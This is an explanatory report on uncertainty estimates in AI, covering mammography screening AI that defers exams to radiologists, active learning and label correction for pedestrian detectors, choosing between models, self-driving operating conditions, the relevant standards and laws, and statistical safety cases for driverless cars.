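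| Study | Exams that look clearly normal to the AI | Exams that look clearly suspicious to the AI | Prospective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verboom | AI clears them | AI recalls the woman | No |
| Eisemann | Radiologists read them, with a "normal" label | Radiologists read them, with an alert if they clear one | Yes |
| MASAI | One radiologist | Two radiologists | Yes, randomised |
| Spanish study | AI clears them | Radiologists read them | Yes |

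When the predicted probability of cancer is low, sorting exams by risk gives much the same result as sorting them by uncertainty, because a probability of 1% means both low risk and low entropy. At 99%, the risk is high but the entropy is again low, so the two methods differ. The Spanish study is therefore real-world evidence for letting AI clear exams, but not for letting it recall women by itself.

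### Why deferral is easier here than on the road

When an AI passes a mammogram to a radiologist, the woman waits no longer than she would have anyway. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's AI alongside normal screening in London. The AI typically finished within 18 minutes of the scan, while the first human reading came about two days after the scan. By contrast, a robotaxi may be blocking an ambulance while it waits for an answer.

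Screening programmes also already employ radiologists, and every exam the AI decides reduces their work, whereas every request for help from a robotaxi adds work for somebody. A sudden rise in deferrals would still cause trouble for a programme that had cut its staff. If it employed only enough radiologists to read 62% of exams and a software fault made the AI defer every exam, their work would rise by about 60%. Images would then wait longer to be read, whereas a similar surge in requests from robotaxis would leave cars stationary.

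Past cases are also more informative in screening than in driving. A biopsy shows within weeks whether a recalled woman has cancer, and later screening rounds reveal many of the cancers that everyone missed. Developers can replay an old exam with any threshold, because the image stays the same whoever reads it. A driving record is harder to replay, since braking earlier would have changed what followed.

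### Confident errors that nobody sees

The most serious risk is that the AI confidently clears a woman who has cancer. In the Dutch study, it would have cleared one 52-year-old woman in whom double reading had found ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. One of the two radiologists had also seen nothing suspicious. One miss in the roughly 7,900 exams that the AI decided is a low rate, but one case is too few for a reliable estimate.

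*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports similar figures from a larger set of Norwegian records. The 70% of exams with the lowest AI scores contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers that screening had found, or about 1 in every 6,700 of those exams. The rate in Eisemann's control group was about 1 in 4,300. Double reading also misses cancers, and the Norwegian records include 1,812 interval cancers, about 1 for every 560 exams. The 3% of exams with the highest AI scores included 344 of these, so a system that also acted on high scores might find more cancers than it lost.

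Still, some of the AI's misses would be hard to defend, because both radiologists had given 12 of the 107 Norwegian cancers a score above 2 on a five-point scale of suspicion. Spot checks would catch few such errors. Suppose a service screens 50,000 women a year, the AI decides 19,000 of the exams, and radiologists check 5% of those. At the Norwegian rate, they would find a missed cancer about once every seven years. Even if the AI became ten times worse, they would find only one or two a year.

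### Thresholds that go out of date

Kelly and colleagues set their AI's threshold using 2016 data and applied that threshold in 2023. At two screening services, the AI flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still separated cancers from normal exams as well as before (AUROC stayed at 0.98), but its scores had shifted, so the old threshold flagged too many women. Differences between scanners can cause such a shift. In the earlier data, the AI flagged 10.9% of exams from a newer Hologic model and 6.3% from an older one. The AI was a second reader whose results did not affect care, but a deferral system depends on thresholds in the same way.

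The researchers noticed the extra recalls and reset the threshold after about two weeks. A shift in the other direction would make the AI clear too many women. That would be more dangerous because it would take longer to notice, as the missed cancers might not appear for two or three years. The London test included only 73 cancers, too few for the researchers to detect a moderate fall in sensitivity.

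Retuning the thresholds on local cases can help. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved their mammography AI to an unfamiliar American screening centre, its accuracy fell. After they trained CoDoC on past cases from that centre, the combination of AI and radiologists still had a specificity 3.2 percentage points higher than the local radiologists alone, with 55% fewer human reads. But retuning requires past cases with known outcomes, which a clinic does not have for a newly installed scanner. The Dutch exams all came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, so the thresholds would need checking elsewhere. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the exact numbers would probably differ in other countries, particularly where only one radiologist reads each exam.

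### Readers and responsibility

Simulations assume that radiologists would read the remaining exams as they did before, but their reading might change. A day of only difficult images could tire them, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) tries to account for this in the deferral rule. They might also look harder if they knew that the AI was uncertain. In the Dutch data, cancer was about as common in the uncertain exams as in the certain ones (8.6 and 9.8 per 1,000), so radiologists would not find cancer in a much larger share of the exams they read, but they would read many fewer easy exams.

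The German study suggests that labels change how radiologists read exams. They spent a median of 16 seconds on exams labelled "normal" and 30 on unlabelled ones. Among exams that the AI rated normal, they found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. That difference is on the edge of statistical significance, and the groups were not randomized, but it is what we would expect if the label led radiologists to look less carefully. If so, the calculation for fully automatic clearing understates how many cancers the AI would miss, because it leaves out those that the radiologists also overlooked.

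It is also unclear who is responsible for an exam that no doctor has read. Britain's screening programme requires two human readers. Eisemann and colleagues call for guidelines on when AI may replace double reading and on the legal consequences. Verboom told RSNA that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

Verboom and colleagues propose a more cautious version, reported in AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammography Practical Applications*, in which the AI decides alone only when it is confident that an exam is normal. In their test, the AI alone made 19% of the recalls, or about 4.5 per 1,000 exams. If radiologists read those exams too, their share of the work would rise by less than half a percentage point, and no woman would be called back for further tests by the AI alone. This version would still miss cancers in exams that the AI confidently but wrongly judged normal.

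## How developers decide whether a model is fit for use

Developers have to decide whether a model is good enough to release before a clinic lets it clear mammograms or a company uses it in driverless taxis. Uncertainty estimates can inform that decision from the start of development. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2025), a survey, sorts methods for estimating uncertainty by the stage at which they are useful, from collecting and labelling data to training and evaluation. A team building a pedestrian detector goes through the same stages, then has to set the conditions in which the car may drive itself and argue that the car is safe in those conditions.

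### Finding rare scenes to label

A test fleet records far more images than people can label. Suppose a team has 1 million unlabelled images, of which 100 show fog, and can label only 10,000. A random selection would contain one foggy image on average. Now suppose the team runs its current detector on every image, and all 100 foggy ones are among the 50,000 with the highest uncertainty. If the team picks 10,000 at random from those 50,000, it gets about 20 foggy images. It labels the 10,000 selected images, retrains the detector and repeats the process, which is called active learning.

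Which images are worth labelling depends on the kind of uncertainty. Some images are so blurred that a person can't label them either, and paying for those labels achieves little. Teams can try to avoid such images by choosing ones on which several networks disagree, since disagreement is the usual, if imperfect, sign of epistemic uncertainty. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which uncertainty about the position of an object's box was also a good guide to which images to label, although the paper classes that uncertainty as aleatoric.

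Active learning can miss errors that the detector makes with high confidence. If the detector misses a person in fog and gives a high probability that the road is empty, the image gets a low uncertainty and nobody labels it. A team therefore needs to label some random images as well, or images from drives picked for other reasons, such as a weather report or a test driver who had to brake. The images chosen by active learning are also a poor test set. In the example, fog is 20 times as common among them as in the full collection, so the detector's calibration error on them would not be a good estimate of its error in ordinary driving.

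### Checking the labels

Labelling often starts from a model's own output. The detector draws boxes around objects, and people correct them. A box slightly too wide is harder to spot than a cyclist labelled as a tram. The confidence score doesn't help, because it applies to the label and not to the edges of the box.

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues tested whether people correct a detector's boxes better when they can see its uncertainty about the edges. They recruited 120 people online to correct 15 street photographs each from KITTI, a widely used collection of driving scenes. Half saw boxes with borders that ran from blue, where the detector's uncertainty about the position was low, to red, where it was high. The other half saw plain boxes. The researchers told the first group to pay particular attention to red boxes but to check every box.

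The researchers scored each box by its overlap with a reference box:

overlap = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

Three of the researchers drew the reference boxes themselves because KITTI's own labels were unreliable. In the 97 images they used, they removed 41 of the 566 original boxes and added 430, nearly all for cars that were small or partly hidden.

| Source of the boxes | Average overlap with the reference (%) | Time per image (seconds) |
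|---|---|---|
| Original KITTI labels | 84.7 | |
| Detector | 86.9 | |
| People without colours | 88.3 | 26.7 |
| People with colours | 89.0 | 24.8 |

The colours raised the overlap by 0.70 percentage points and cut the time by 7.2%. The gain in overlap is tiny in absolute terms, equivalent to reducing the sideways error of a 40-pixel-wide box from 2.5 pixels to 2.3. But people without colours improved on the detector by only 1.4 points, so the colours increased their contribution by about half. Saving two seconds per image would also save more than 500 hours over a million images.

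The evidence for better quality is stronger than the evidence for saved time. In their main analysis, the researchers tested only for an improvement. In a stricter analysis that allowed for a change in either direction, the gain in quality was still significant (p = 0.030) but the gain in time was not (p = 0.086). When they also adjusted for the initial quality of the detector's boxes, the gain in quality shrank to 0.40 points and was no longer significant. The benefit came mainly from images on which the detector was less certain, where the adjusted gain in quality was 0.55 points and significant. On easy images, the colours made no clear difference to quality or time.

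The colours did change which boxes people edited. Without the colours, people were less likely to edit a box the more uncertain the detector was about it. With them, people were more likely to edit uncertain boxes, and they edited the most certain ones, shown in blue, less often than the group without colours did. That saves effort if the blue boxes are right. If one is wrong and nobody corrects it, the mistake goes into the training data and the next detector learns from it. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest returning some low-uncertainty boxes for explicit review and tracking how often people correct them.

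A coloured border also can't flag a person the detector has missed, because there is no box to colour. The researchers scored only objects that already had boxes, so the results don't show whether watching for red borders made people overlook objects without boxes. They didn't retrain a detector on the corrected labels to see whether it improved.

### Choosing between models

After training several detectors, the team must choose one. A less accurate detector can be the better choice if the car can slow down when confidence is low. Suppose detector A makes 40 errors in 1,000 detections and detector B makes 50. A's 100 least confident detections include 15 of its errors, while B's include 40. If the car treats those 100 detections with caution, A leaves 25 errors in the other 900 and B leaves 10. B is then the better choice, provided it does not fail to detect more people than A does.

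Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, tested whether a picture of a model's uncertainty helps people compare models and judge them correctly. Their 196 participants, recruited online, imagined that they ran a company and had to choose software that recognises handwritten digits. Of these, 96 saw only accuracy figures, while the other 100 also saw a map made by a method called Unsupervised DeepView. The map showed a dot for every image in the dataset, shading that marked the uncertain ones, and a few examples of each kind. The method counts an image as uncertain if the model is unsure about it or if someone could easily alter the image to fool the model.

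The researchers had three hypotheses:

1. The map supports trust calibration, meaning that people trust a better model more than a worse one.
2. People find the map a more satisfying explanation than figures alone.
3. People find the map more trustworthy than figures alone.

As a baseline, all participants compared two models using only their accuracy figures. One had 99% test accuracy and 80% validation accuracy, and the other had 95% and 90%. The researchers considered the second model better because the wide gap between the first model's figures suggested that it had memorised its examples. Participants also rated the second model higher, by 0.58 points on a six-point scale (p < 0.001), so the figures alone were enough for them to trust the better model more.

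The map group then compared two more models with the same accuracy figures. The first marked few images as uncertain, and those looked badly written, while the second marked many, and its labels made less sense. Participants rated the first model 0.60 points better (p < 0.001), so Newen and colleagues regard their first hypothesis as confirmed. The results did not support their other two hypotheses.

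| Comparison of the map with figures alone | Difference in average rating | p |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (5-point scale) | 0.11 | 0.248 |
| Trust in the explanation (7-point scale) | 0.07 | 0.933 |
| Mistrust of the explanation (7-point scale) | 0.26, more mistrust with the map | 0.070 |

Newen and colleagues call the difference in mistrust statistically significant, but it misses the 0.05 threshold they had set. They suspect that the map seemed obscure because it takes longer to explain than a percentage. In the comments, 12% of those who saw the map said they liked it, and 5% found its background colour confusing. A technical error also dropped one question from the trust scale.

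Even the support for the first hypothesis is weaker than it looks, because the better model also had fewer uncertain images. Of the 85 people who explained their choice, 36 based it on the number of uncertain images and 29 on whether the example labels made sense. Someone who simply prefers the model with less uncertainty would choose correctly in this experiment, but in practice would pick an overconfident model over a well-calibrated one.

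The participants were mostly lay people choosing between digit classifiers, though a few studied computer science. The results may not carry over to an engineer comparing pedestrian detectors, who can run further tests, knows the usual pitfalls and may be held responsible for a crash.

There is little evidence on how practising engineers respond to uncertainty estimates. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026), a review, holds that these estimates let engineers judge how credible a prediction is, see where they need more data and avoid overconfidence. The review reasonably describes how engineers could use the estimates, but does not measure whether they do so. Few published interview or survey studies examine whether the estimates change driving engineers' trust in a model, or whether they have ever led a team to delay a release.

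### Setting the operating conditions

A self-driving car only has to work within its operational design domain, the conditions in which its developer intends it to drive itself. These include the area, road types, speed limits, weather and light, as the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Developers can set these limits by comparing the detector's errors and uncertainty across conditions, for instance using the failure rates that CUBICS calculates for each situation.

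Once a limit exists, the car has to recognise when it reaches it, and that measurement is uncertain too. Suppose tests show that a car is safe at its normal speed when visibility is at least 150 metres. It estimates visibility from its own sensors, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 20 metres. If the car stops driving itself when the estimate falls below 150, it will still be driving half of the time when the true visibility is exactly 150. To reduce that to 5%, the developer needs a margin:

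threshold = 150 + 1.64 × 20 = 183 metres

The margin makes the service less useful, because it means the car will not drive in some safe conditions. A more accurate visibility estimate would allow a smaller margin. The calculation fails if the estimate is badly wrong in some conditions, and NHTSA suspects that Tesla's monitor has this problem in glare, fog and dust.

### What standards and laws require

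Several standards and laws deal with a system's limits. None of those below requires a numerical uncertainty estimate for each output.

| Standard or law | What it covers | Must the system detect its own limits? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles when nothing is broken | Only where the developer relies on this to reduce risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Only where the developer relies on this to reduce risk |
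| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane keeping | Yes |
| UN Regulation 171 | Level 2 driver assistance | Partly |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Driverless vehicles | Yes |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Automated driving systems | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | High-risk AI, but not cars directly | No |

ISO 21448 (2022) is an international standard for hazards that arise even when every component works as designed. In the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's software discarded Herzberg's tracking history, as its developers had designed it to do. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough and search for the unknown ones. Uncertainty estimates can help with the search, since a cluster of images with high uncertainty may reveal a scenario nobody had listed.

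ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies a similar approach to machine learning. It covers the data, the training, the argument that the AI is safe enough, and monitoring after release, but leaves the methods and thresholds to the developer. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

The UN rules bind manufacturers in the countries that apply them. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. When the system can't continue, it must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. It must also switch off any film or game on the car's built-in screens at that point, according to the copy of the regulation hosted by MarkLines, an automotive information service. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts to bring itself to a stop after at least 10 seconds. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation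 allows, the car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. The manufacturer must also have a way to detect conditions that shorten the sensors' range and to compensate for them, for example by slowing the car.

Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, which "support – but do not replace" the driver, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The system must respond to the limits it can detect, but the regulation allows for the possibility that it may not recognise them all and relies on the driver for the rest. This is realistic, but it does not solve the problem in the Tesla crashes, where a driver who gets no alert may think all is well. The regulation does not apply in the United States, where those crashes happened.

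Since 2022, EU Regulation 2022/1426 has required driverless vehicles to recognise the boundaries of their operational design domain and anticipate when they are about to leave it. A 2026 amendment adds requirements for automated valet parking. Both texts are on EUR-Lex.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the regulation was expected to take effect in about a month, but a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months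 to object. The regulation will not take effect before the end of January 2027, and it will not take effect at all if more than a fifth of the parties object.

The other version, Global Technical Regulation 26, has no direct legal force. Each country decides how much of it to adopt, and a country that can't adopt it has to explain why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own law.

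Officials are still working out how to apply the new rules. In October 2026 they held the first of a series of workshops on the subject, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under the new rules.

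The EU AI Act is broader but sets less specific limits. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give users instructions that state its accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and the provider must declare the accuracy figures. A provider could meet these duties with an average accuracy and a list of known weaknesses, without attaching an uncertainty estimate to any output.

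In the Act as passed in 2024, these articles apply to many medical devices, which would include screening software, but not directly to cars. The EU regulates cars through its vehicle approval laws, and the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those laws. The articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

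### Safety cases and the problem of measuring safety

The new UN rules require manufacturers to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Manufacturers must also report serious incidents after release and run a safety management system that auditors can inspect, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

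Carmakers object that the draft regulation sets a vague standard. It required a system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, told NHTSA that the draft neither defined that baseline nor explained how to show that a system meets it. The group also objected to the rule that a system shall not cause collisions, arguing that no system can rule out every obscured sensor or unpredictable road user. It supported the regulation overall but asked for measurable criteria. Manufacturers have an interest in rules they can be sure of passing, but the group is right that two assessors could read the same safety case and disagree.

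A measurable criterion would be hard to check before release, however. Suppose that a car fails at a constant rate of r per mile, and that failures are independent. Then

chance of no failures in d miles = e^(−r × d)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a developer has to drive far enough that a car with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

e^(−r × d) = 0.05, so d = 3.0 ÷ r

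American drivers are involved in slightly more than one death per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to support a claim that its rate is below one per 100 million. The table assumes 100 cars that drive day and night at an average of 25 mph.

| Claim: fewer than one failure per | Miles needed with no failures | Time for 100 cars | Miles needed if one failure occurs |
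|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 3 million | 7 weeks | 4.7 million |
| 10 million miles | 30 million | 1.4 years | 47 million |
| 100 million miles | 300 million | 14 years | 474 million |

The EU's 2022 rules give an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the same formula, showing that a system meets this target would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for the 100 cars. Even if there had been no deaths in Waymo's first 127 million driverless miles, they could only have supported a claim of fewer than one death per 42 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but developers update their software every few weeks. Miles driven with an old version are evidence about a new one only to the extent that the developer can show the changes did no harm.

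### An uncertainty estimate as evidence

Developers therefore have to build much of their argument from smaller claims that they can test. Suppose a developer wants to claim that its car fails to respond to a pedestrian in fewer than 1 in 20,000 encounters. Testing that directly would take 60,000 encounters without a failure. Alternatively, the developer could divide the claim in two:

1. The detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000. Supporting this takes 3,000 encounters without a miss.
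2. When the detector misses someone, its uncertainty estimate rises and the car slows down in time in at least 95% of cases. Supporting this takes 59 misses in which the car always slowed down, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%.

Together the two claims give 1/1,000 × 5% = 1/20,000, after about 3,060 tests instead of 60,000. (The combined confidence is a little lower, at least 90%, because either claim could be wrong.)

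The weak point is the source of the 59 misses. If the detector missed nobody in 3,000 encounters, the developer has to produce misses artificially, perhaps with simulated fog or a deliberately weakened detector. As with runtime monitors, results on artificial failures may be too optimistic. If the uncertainty estimate catches only half of the misses on real roads, the car fails in 1 encounter in 2,000, ten times the claimed rate. The developer therefore has to explain in the safety case why the artificial misses resemble real ones. Simulations may also differ from real driving, and under the UN rules authorities can ask for further tests if they doubt a manufacturer's simulator.

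A developer might instead offer a good average score, such as a calibration error of 0.02 over a million detections. This is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose that 100 of those detections are people in fog whom the detector labels "signpost" with 99% confidence. Even counted separately from all the others, they would add only

100 ÷ 1,000,000 × 0.99 = 0.0001

to the calibration error. A regulator who saw it rise from 0.0200 to 0.0201 would have no reason to worry. Separate results for each condition, including the number of people missed, are more useful.

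Distance records hide rare conditions in the same way. If fog makes up 1% of driving, 300 million miles without a death include only 3 million in fog. Those 3 million miles support, by the formula above, a claim of fewer than one death per million miles in fog, 100 times weaker than the claim for driving overall. A developer with that record could keep its cars out of fog or slow them down there until it had better evidence.

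Developers rely on more than one figure to decide whether to release a system. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* treats the decision as an assessment of the remaining risk and proposes 12 criteria for it, which cover cybersecurity as well as system safety. Uncertainty estimates could contribute to several parts of such a review, but they don't show whether an attacker could take control of the car.

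Developers can also test the safety case after release, when they no longer have to rely on artificial failures. Suppose they assumed that a monitor would raise one alarm per 1,000 miles. If the 100 cars together drive 60,000 miles a day, developers should see about 60 alarms. If they see 120, they know within a day that something has changed, long before they could learn it from crashes. A fall to 20 deserves as much attention, because the monitor may no longer be detecting the conditions it was meant to detect.
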